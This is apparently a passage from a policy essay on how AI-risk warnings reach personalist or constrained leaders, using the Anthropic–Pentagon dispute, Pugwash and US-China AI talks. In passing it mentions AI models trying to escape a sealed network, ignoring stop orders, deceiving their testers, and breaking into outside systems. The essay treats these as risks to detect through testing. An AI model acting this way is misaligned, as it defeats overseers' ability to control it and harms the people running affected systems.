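Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, who judged in 2018 how close Xi had come to personalist rule, have since studied elected leaders. They call a party personalist if it exists mainly to further its leader's career. *The Origins of Elected Strongmen* (2024), a summary of their book by the think tank CNAS, says they measured personalism in the parties of elected leaders from 1991 to 2020 and found that the rise of personalist parties is contributing to the decline of democracies.

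Their explanation resembles the account of a dictator's inner circle. Politicians in an established party usually expect to outlast the leader, so they have a reason to object when the leader does damage. According to *The Origins of Elected Strongmen*, CEIBS's abstract of the research, personalist parties have neither the incentive nor the capacity to object. Voters also take cues from politicians they trust, which is partly why a united ruling party can make an abuse of power look normal (Democracy Paradox, *Erica Frantz Says Personality Parties are Democracies' Latest Threat*, interview, 2026).

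Some of the causation may run the other way, since a politician who plans to dismantle checks has good reason to build a party that will not object. The book also measures harm to democracy, not how leaders handle warnings. Voters can still remove such a leader, as they did in Brazil and Poland, though Frantz warns that this becomes less likely as the leader consolidates power.

In a Politico essay quoted by Political Wire, the three researchers apply their finding to the Republican Party, whose leader they think has disproportionate influence over it. Neither Trump nor Xi founded the party he leads, and in both countries it is unclear how far a leader can weaken an old party from within.

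### Has American foreign policy become personalist?

Elizabeth Saunders, a political scientist at Columbia University, told Kralev in an interview that the United States now has "the foreign policy of a personalist dictatorship". She blames Congress for giving up its role, especially in trade. She also blames a 2024 ruling that she thinks frees the presidency from legal constraint. In *The Personalist Global Order*, Gunitsky and Sinanoglu (2026) describe three nuclear-armed leaders, evidently Trump, Putin and Xi, who have got rid of anyone willing to tell them no.

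The way Trump gets advice gives these claims some support. According to ECFR's *One battle after another*, his administration dismantled the process agencies used to vet options before the president saw them. Factions now compete to persuade him that their option will bring him the biggest win. In the Carnegie Endowment's *What sets Trump's foreign policy apart this term?*, Aaron David Miller points out that one trusted envoy, Steven Witkoff, has handled talks on Iran, Ukraine and Gaza. A warning about AI would do badly in such a contest, because a president has nothing to announce when a disaster doesn't happen.

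Goldgeier and Saunders argued in *The Unconstrained Presidency*, during Trump's first term, that checks on the president had been eroding since long before Trump took office, so a more cautious successor would inherit much the same freedom. *The Trump-Xi Summit*, from the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, compares Trump and Xi as potential "leaders for life" but accepts that Trump still works within a system where power can be contested.

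"Personalist" therefore fits some of an American president's powers much better than others. He can order a nuclear launch alone, and he can reach an understanding like the one in Shenzhen without asking the Senate. But he cannot stop a company from suing him or a state from passing its own AI law.

### How presidents have made AI policy

In October 2023 Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months later, on his first day back in office. He could do so alone because Congress had not written the requirement into law.

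Other institutions have resisted more effectively. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a measure from a budget bill that would have kept states from regulating AI for years. That September California passed a law requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. In December Trump ordered the justice department to challenge state AI laws, but he could not repeal them himself.

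Events in the spring of 2026 showed more clearly who advises the US president. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Fortune (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called an urgent meeting to warn the chiefs of Wall Street banks about it. Officials then drafted an executive order under which companies could voluntarily show new models to the government before release.

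Trump postponed the signing ceremony for the AI executive order on 21 May, hours before it was due to start. According to Fortune, David Sacks, who had stepped down as his AI adviser in March, had called him to object, and so had Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Semafor adds that the industry's campaign succeeded because it also appealed to officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice-president's office. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) gives Trump's own dislike of regulation as the main reason. Some sources in Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said the reason was that several chief executives could not attend.

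Trump signed an order on 2 June that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). The government cannot use the order to block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). Officials finished the testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

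The warning about Mythos reached senior officials quickly, and both Anthropic and OpenAI favoured the review. A few phone calls could still delay it, because the order depended on one person. Lobbyists must persuade many legislators to change a law, so in this respect the episode looks more like rule by one leader than divided government. But the delay lasted only twelve days, and the voluntary review survived.

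### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The best test of American checks on an AI decision began as a contract dispute. The two sides do not dispute most of the facts, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The military had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the proposed limits came from knowing how the models behave and fail. The limits were both safety advice from the models' developer and a condition of sale, and the Pentagon treated them as the latter.

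On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he threatened to declare it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to protect sensitive systems from sabotage, or to declare it essential to national security and compel it to comply. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, Trump posted an order telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and several began to comply that day. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that the company was trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

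The government's whole rationale is in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, after both posts. Two days later Under Secretary Emil Michael, who wrote it, emailed Amodei about a revised contract and said, "I think we are very close here." Officials decided before they had the analysis, much as McDermott would expect of a leader who acts on instinct.

Hegseth had invoked two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The D.C. Circuit's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) conflicts with the other court's ruling.

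| | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | A 2010 provision on national security systems | A 2018 act on federal purchases of information technology |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Claude's restrictions | The Pentagon's limits exist only in the contract, and Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a deployed model | Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and these have stopped tasks that government users requested |
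| Why the government acted | To punish a critic | Because Anthropic refused a term the Pentagon considered essential |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |

The difference in wording explains part of the conflict, because "any person" is easier to apply to an American company in a contract dispute. The judges also drew different conclusions from similar facts. The refusals the appeals court mentions include, at least in the government's argument, a case at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The California court found that this agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had promptly worked to fix the problem.

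Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in her dissent that the 2018 act does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Thayer (2026) makes the best case for the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that an army cannot plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses. That would be a good reason to buy from another supplier, and the California court agreed that the Pentagon was free to do so. The court objected to the additional penalties, such as Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic.

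The California court first blocked the government's actions on 26 March, 27 days after Trump's post, and issued its final ruling five months later. The designation that the appeals court upheld was still in force in November. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree. When Beijing stopped Ant Group's share listing in 2020, the company had no comparable way to challenge the decision.

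The courts could protect a company that gave a warning but could not make the government heed it. Neither court had to decide whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he could choose from many other suppliers that had never raised its concerns. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. If so, the next supplier that doubts its own system has more reason to keep quiet, as members of Putin's AI commission do.

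### How a constrained government misjudged Iraq

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The formal checks were working. Congress had asked for the estimate, the press was free, and both chambers voted by wide margins that month to authorise war. In 2005, after investigators in Iraq had disproved the estimate, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons.

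The agencies had competent people. Iraq had bought thousands of aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Energy Department's centrifuge specialists thought the tubes were more suitable for ordinary rockets, and they were right. The estimate recorded their dissent, but the majority view prevailed. Much of the evidence for mobile biological laboratories came from one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, whom the CIA could not question until after the invasion. Agreement among agencies that relied on him added little evidence, as did agreement among the five advisers in the earlier example, who all repeated the leader's favourite.

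The commission found no sign that political pressure had changed the analysts' conclusions, though its mandate did not cover how policymakers used them. Advisers' fear of their leader is therefore not enough to explain the failure. Shared authority did help afterwards, when a Senate committee published a damning report in 2004 and Congress reorganised the intelligence agencies that December. Russia has published no comparable inquiry into its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. But the American inquiries came too late to prevent the Iraq war.

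### When vetoes protect the dangerous option

The more veto players a government has, the harder it is to change policy. Suppose, for illustration, that the House, the Senate and the president each have a 70 percent chance of supporting a pause on frontier AI, and that they decide independently. The chance that all three agree is 34 percent (0.7³), while a single leader with the same inclination would pause 70 percent of the time. Requiring all three to agree also makes reckless acts less likely. If each has a 30 percent chance of supporting one, all three agree less than 3 percent of the time.

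Whether vetoes make people safer therefore depends on what happens if nobody decides anything. A nuclear first strike needs an order, and so does connecting AI to a launch system, so extra vetoes reduce the danger. Companies, however, keep developing frontier AI unless someone stops them. A veto on a pause lets that risky activity continue, and companies that oppose the pause need to win over only one veto holder.

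In practice the players are not independent, and a shock can sway them all at once. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance powers, within 45 days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Shared authority also lets more people act on their own. California did not need Washington's permission to regulate its developers, and Anthropic limited access to Mythos on its own. Such steps cannot halt a national industry, but they can begin before a president is convinced of the risk.

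### Concentrated and shared authority compared

In the table, "moderate" means that several documented cases point the same way, and "weak" means that the support comes from theory or very few cases. No entry has strong evidence for AI. The United States belongs in both columns, depending on whether a president can decide alone.

| Effect on | Concentrated authority | Evidence | Shared authority | Evidence |
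|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of a decision | Fast in either direction once the leader has decided, which may itself take years | Moderate: Soviet test pauses, the end of zero-COVID, Trump's ban on Claude | Slow, except after a shock | Moderate: Congress took years to restrict nuclear tests but 45 days to pass the Patriot Act |
| Accuracy of advice | Probably worse, because advisers depend on the leader | Weak: models, and a few cases such as the invasion of Ukraine | Experts can record dissent, but others may ignore it | Weak: the Iraq estimate shows both |
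| Correction of error | Usually waits until the leader changes his mind | Moderate: zero-COVID, the crackdown on Chinese technology companies | Courts, inquiries and elections can force it, often late or only in part | Moderate: the Anthropic rulings, the Iraq inquiries |
| Durability of a policy | Lasts as long as the leader wants it, and is uncertain afterwards | Weak: Gaddafi kept his promise, Khrushchev ended his test pause | Laws are hard to repeal, but a president's orders are not | Weak for laws; moderate for orders, given the fate of Biden's |

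## How could AI warnings reach a leader who decides alone?

Someone who fails to persuade an American president can still try Congress, a court or a state legislature. In a personalist regime, a warning has to get past the people around the leader and then convince him. Nobody has tested a way to do this with warnings about AI. The longest record of similar attempts comes from nuclear scientists, who argued for decades with colleagues from rival states, hoping those colleagues would persuade their own governments.

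### Scientists who meet across a rivalry

In 1955 Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto on the danger of nuclear war. Two years later, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, and the Pugwash conferences have continued ever since. They are the classic example of Track II diplomacy, meaning unofficial talks between people who know their governments' concerns but do not speak for them.

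The best-documented claim of Pugwash's influence concerns missile defence. A country's missile defences may not make it safer, because its rival can respond by building more missiles. If both sides had defences, each would also have a reason to strike first in a crisis, because its defences would then face only the missiles the other had left. *Arms Control Physics* (von Hippel, 1989) describes American scientists making part of this argument to senior Soviet scientists in 1964 and proposing a treaty. In 1972 the two governments signed a treaty that limited each to two defended sites.

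Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* credits the scientists with much of this. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* re-examines his evidence and finds it strong on the first step, that American scientists persuaded Soviet ones. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after more informal meetings with Americans. *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers*, in Physics Today, reports that Soviet physicists later wrote to American colleagues that American physicists had played key roles in convincing senior Soviet ones.

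There is weaker evidence that those scientists then persuaded the Soviet leadership. They had access to Leonid Brezhnev, who led the country from 1964, but hardly any record survives of what they told him. He may have concluded that missile defences did not work, so the country would lose little by giving them up. According to the re-examination, this is about as likely as the scientists' argument having been crucial.

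Such meetings can also inform a leader by exposing disagreements among the country's own experts and officials. At a Pugwash meeting in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist spoke in favour of limiting missile defences and a Soviet military official spoke against it. Their disagreement caught the attention of political leaders in Moscow. At home, a ministry might have settled the matter before anyone senior heard of it.

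*History of Philanthropy Literature Review* (Karnofsky 2019) reports that Gorbachev later told Joseph Rotblat, the founder of Pugwash, that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views on nuclear weapons. He may have been flattering Rotblat, and one of those scientists, Velikhov, was already his close adviser. Still, the Pugwash meetings were cheap, with the American branch asking for $50,000 in 1963 and managing on about half of that in most years.

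### Chinese scientists and their instructions

Chinese scientists attended early Pugwash meetings too. *China's "People's Diplomacy" and the Pugwash Conferences* finds that high-ranking party officials helped choose the delegates, shape their message and set their aims, which included winning over sympathetic foreigners. China's involvement under Mao ended with the 1960 Moscow conference, according to Barrett (2022).

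*Controlled Exchanges* (Wang 2019) describes a second attempt that began in May 1988, when the American physicist Wolfgang Panofsky met about thirty Chinese scientists and analysts, many of them bomb designers, in Beijing. Zhu Guangya, a leader of the weapons programme, did not attend, but he had obtained clearance from the Central Military Commission for the talks to begin. During a second round that October, his colleagues reported to him every night, and he suggested questions to ask and opinions to express.

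This channel worked very well for getting foreign arguments to powerful people, but it also carried instructions back down. At the May meeting, Panofsky criticised American nuclear doctrine, while no Chinese participant directly questioned any part of China's policy. A foreign scientist in such a meeting cannot tell whether a Chinese colleague agrees with him or only has permission to appear to agree.

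Wang thinks the talks may have helped persuade China to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and sign the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996. But Zhu and his colleagues also used what they knew about arms control abroad to predict that the United States would propose a complete test ban, and they persuaded their government to speed up its nuclear tests in 1986 and again in 1992. China announced a halt on 29 July 1996, hours after the last test in the series. An AI laboratory that learned from foreign colleagues that a pause was likely could likewise hurry to finish its largest training runs.

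The talks also depended on politics that the scientists could not control. They lapsed after the Tiananmen crackdown of June 1989 and resumed in 1991. A related programme between the two countries' weapons laboratories ended in 1999 amid accusations that China had stolen American nuclear secrets.

### The current talks on AI

The closest counterpart to Pugwash is the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Andrew Yao convened the first in October 2023 with the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). At the fifth, in London in 2026, participants warned that within a year people with minimal technical skill would have some of the cyberattack abilities of states, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the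 IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

Since 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have held a separate series of talks on AI and national security. Two private foundations paid for the first five years, and the teams met in neutral countries (Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024)). The teams published a shared glossary in 2024. Participants in the fourteenth round, in Munich in February 2026, worked on the meaning of "loss of control", according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026). This work is useful because the Chinese terms are ambiguous.

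In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), the former American official David Edelman says such talks give governments hundred-hour discussions that officials rarely have time for, and that officials can disown any idea that comes out of them. His colleague Ryan Hass adds that progress is uneven, with several meetings that seem to achieve nothing before one that achieves something.

There is some evidence that international contacts have influenced Chinese institutions. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces China's AI safety association partly to Chinese scientists being included in foreign meetings and statements, including the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. There is much less evidence that such contacts have influenced Xi, who was already warning of loss of control a month before the Munich round.

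### How many lines should lead to the leader?

A leader who hears about AI from only one official cannot tell whether reassuring reports mean the systems are safe or the official is hiding problems. He could ask company engineers, military testers and university scientists to study the same systems and report to him separately.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 systems are dangerous. Each reporting line flags half of the dangerous systems, suppresses or misses the rest, and raises a false alarm about one in ten safe systems.

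| When the leader acts | Dangerous systems caught | False alarms | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| His only line warns | 50 | 90 | 36% |
| Any of three lines warns | 88 | 244 | 26% |
| At least two of three lines warn | 50 | 25 | 66% |

Three reporting lines catch many more dangers than one, but they also raise many more false alarms. If the leader waits until two lines agree, he catches as many dangers as with one line and can trust the warnings far more. This assumes that the lines are independent. If all three reports pass through one aide who stops half of them, the leader learns of 44 dangerous systems, fewer than he would through a single direct line.

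Separate reporting lines are little better than one once everyone knows which answer the leader wants. In 1941, Soviet military intelligence, diplomats and the secret police's foreign agents all sent Stalin signs that Germany was about to invade, and he dismissed them as disinformation. Filipp Golikov, who headed military intelligence, knew what Stalin believed and told him that such reports were probably a British or German trick.

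Warnings also have to get through from the bottom, and in Wuhan in 2019 the disease-reporting system went unused. Formal duties to report AI incidents are multiplying. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* notes that China's frameworks require rapid reporting of serious incidents and that New York's law sets a limit of about 72 hours. These reports go to a regulator, and in Beijing someone still has to pass them on to Xi. Engineers would be harder to silence if they could file reports without a manager's approval and managers could not delete every copy.

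### Showing the leader the danger

McDermott's account of overconfident leaders suggests that a demonstration could influence them more than a memorandum, because it gives them feedback they seldom get from disasters, which are rare. In 1972 the Soviet General Staff briefed Brezhnev on the effects of an American first strike, then asked him to press a button that would launch missiles with dummy warheads. General Andrian Danilevich, who was there, told American interviewers two decades later that Brezhnev turned pale, that his hand shook and that he asked the defence minister several times whether it was really an exercise.

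The main evidence for this scene is one man's memory. Brezhnev signed the missile defence treaty the same year, but negotiations had begun in 1969, and his fear did not stop the Soviet arsenal from growing through the 1970s.

The dangers of AI are easier to demonstrate than those of nuclear war. Engineers could put a model in a sealed copy of a power company's network. The leader could watch it look for a way out, or he could order it to stop and see whether it obeyed. The engineers could repeat the test in front of him with changes he chose, which would make the result harder to stage.

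A demonstration could also backfire, because a leader who sees a model break into a network may decide he wants it as a weapon. Showing him the failure of a system he already relies on, such as a command tool that misreads a false alarm, would carry less of that risk. But the officials who bought the system would have a strong reason to block the test.

### Protecting the person who reports

The earlier rule for when Putin's advisers would speak up applies to engineers too. If staying silent would be five times as bad for an engineer as raising a false alarm, the engineer reports a danger only when it is more than 20 percent likely. If the leader halves the penalty for false alarms, the threshold falls to 10 percent.

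Aviation has a working model for getting people to report their mistakes. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintended violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Pilots trust the arrangement because NASA cannot punish them and the regulator has kept its promise for decades.

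In a personalist regime, no agency is beyond the leader's reach, so any promise to protect officials who give warnings comes from the person they fear. Saddam Hussein's officials had the same reason to doubt his order to cooperate with weapons inspectors. A leader would have to show repeatedly that he meant the promise, ideally by promoting someone whose warning turned out to be wrong. I know of no personalist leader who has done this for a safety warning.

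Confidential reporting is more feasible for hazards that don't embarrass anyone powerful, which is probably why China has a similar system for civil aviation. Reporting a faulty sensor threatens few careers, but an engineer who reports that a national AI model deceives its testers may be accusing the minister who approved it.

### Should a warning appeal to the leader's own power?

Soviet leaders mostly took up ideas that served something they already wanted, so an adviser who wants Xi or Putin to take the risk of losing control of AI seriously could describe it as a threat to the leader's rule. That description is accurate, but it also affects how the leader responds. The first two responses in the table resemble what Beijing and Moscow have already done, and the others are guesses.

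| How the adviser describes the danger | What the leader might order | What he might miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI could weaken the leadership's hold on the country | More checks on what chatbots tell the public | A politically obedient system that fails in a crisis |
| Foreigners could control the country's AI | Models built at home | Faults in those models |
| A developer could build in a secret loyalty | Audits, and loyal officials inside the companies | Engineers who stop talking because of those officials |
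| Terrorists could use AI for an attack | Limits on who may use the strongest models | Harm that no user intended |
| An agent kept running after its operators told it to stop | Shutdown tests before deployment | Dangers that no test reveals |

The first description is the most likely to win attention but also to lead to censorship, which Chinese officials already know how to carry out. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Chinese idea of safe AI differs fundamentally from the Western one, so an adviser who asks only for "safety" may also get more censorship.

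A leader's fear that an AI model is secretly loyal to someone else looks more promising. Auditors need much the same methods to find a goal that a traitor hid in a model as to find one that arose by accident in training, so a leader who funded this research out of suspicion would also be funding technical safety.

Participants in recent talks have mostly focused on the threat of terrorism, which Beijing and Washington both want to prevent. In a commentary proposing an agenda for official talks, Tsinghua CISS calls misuse the area most likely to produce early results. The London declaration is mainly about attacks by non-state groups and mentions loss of control among the broader challenges ahead. This focus is sensible diplomacy, but it could teach leaders that the danger lies in other people's use of AI. An adviser can limit the damage by pairing the warning with a specific remedy, as Adamsky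 did in 1963 when he gave Khrushchev a treaty to propose.

### Warnings from a rival country

In April 1941 Winston Churchill sent Stalin a warning about German troop movements. Stalin correctly suspected that Britain wanted to draw him into the war, but the warning was true. A leader who considers only what a foreign messenger stands to gain can have good reason to be suspicious and still reject accurate information.

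Chinese leaders had a similar experience with nuclear testing in 1963, when the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed their partial test ban. Premier Zhou Enlai asked Zhu Guangya for a report. Zhu titled it "The Ban on Nuclear Tests Is a Big Scam" and argued that the main purpose was to keep China from getting the bomb. Wang notes that President Kennedy did hope to use the treaty for that purpose. The ban also reduced fallout, but a Chinese official would have seen the threat to China's bomb program first.

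The first official American–Chinese talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, ran into the same suspicion. AP's *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (2024) reports that the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese protested against American "restrictions and pressure". *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) cites attendees who said the Chinese side dismissed runaway AI as an academic concern and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, the American national security adviser at the time of the talks, says in the same article that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". Hass also blames poor preparation, calling the meeting "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different agendas.

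American companies are even more awkward messengers. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) attacks a policy paper describing a future where America stays 12 to 24 months ahead, which Anthropic published in May, the month of the Beijing summit. The Next Web calls Anthropic the most hawkish American laboratory on China. Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* reports that some Chinese commentators think such companies talk about national security to show how important they are. Analysts at Fudan University noticed that Anthropic attached strict conditions to its idea of a pause, saying that one laboratory stopping alone would achieve much less. That describes the problem fairly, but to a suspicious reader it sounds like a request for others to stop.

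Chinese participants in the unofficial talks place much of the blame on Washington. Xiao, Sun and colleagues write in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026) that treating China only as a rival leaves less room to work on shared risks. The CISS commentary describes the main obstacle as more political than technical and asks that no new sanctions be imposed before official talks. Like the American warnings, these arguments serve their own side's interests. Edelman does not expect either side to get over its distrust, but argues that the talks can rest on mutual interest instead.

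A foreign warning is easier to believe when giving it could hurt the messenger. Anthropic's report that its own models had broken into outside systems is better evidence for a Chinese reader than its policy papers, because the report exposed the company to investigations and lawsuits. A suspicious official could still read it as an advertisement for how powerful the models are.

The surest way to warn such a leader is for the leader's own people to find the danger. A foreign laboratory could publish the test that exposed a fault, so that Chinese engineers could run it on a Chinese model and report the result to Beijing as their own. MiniMax's account of M4 shows that Chinese companies can make and publish such findings. This method doesn't require governments to trust each other, but it works only for dangers that a test can reproduce. The foreign laboratory would also have to accept that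 the test might help someone build a better cyberweapon.
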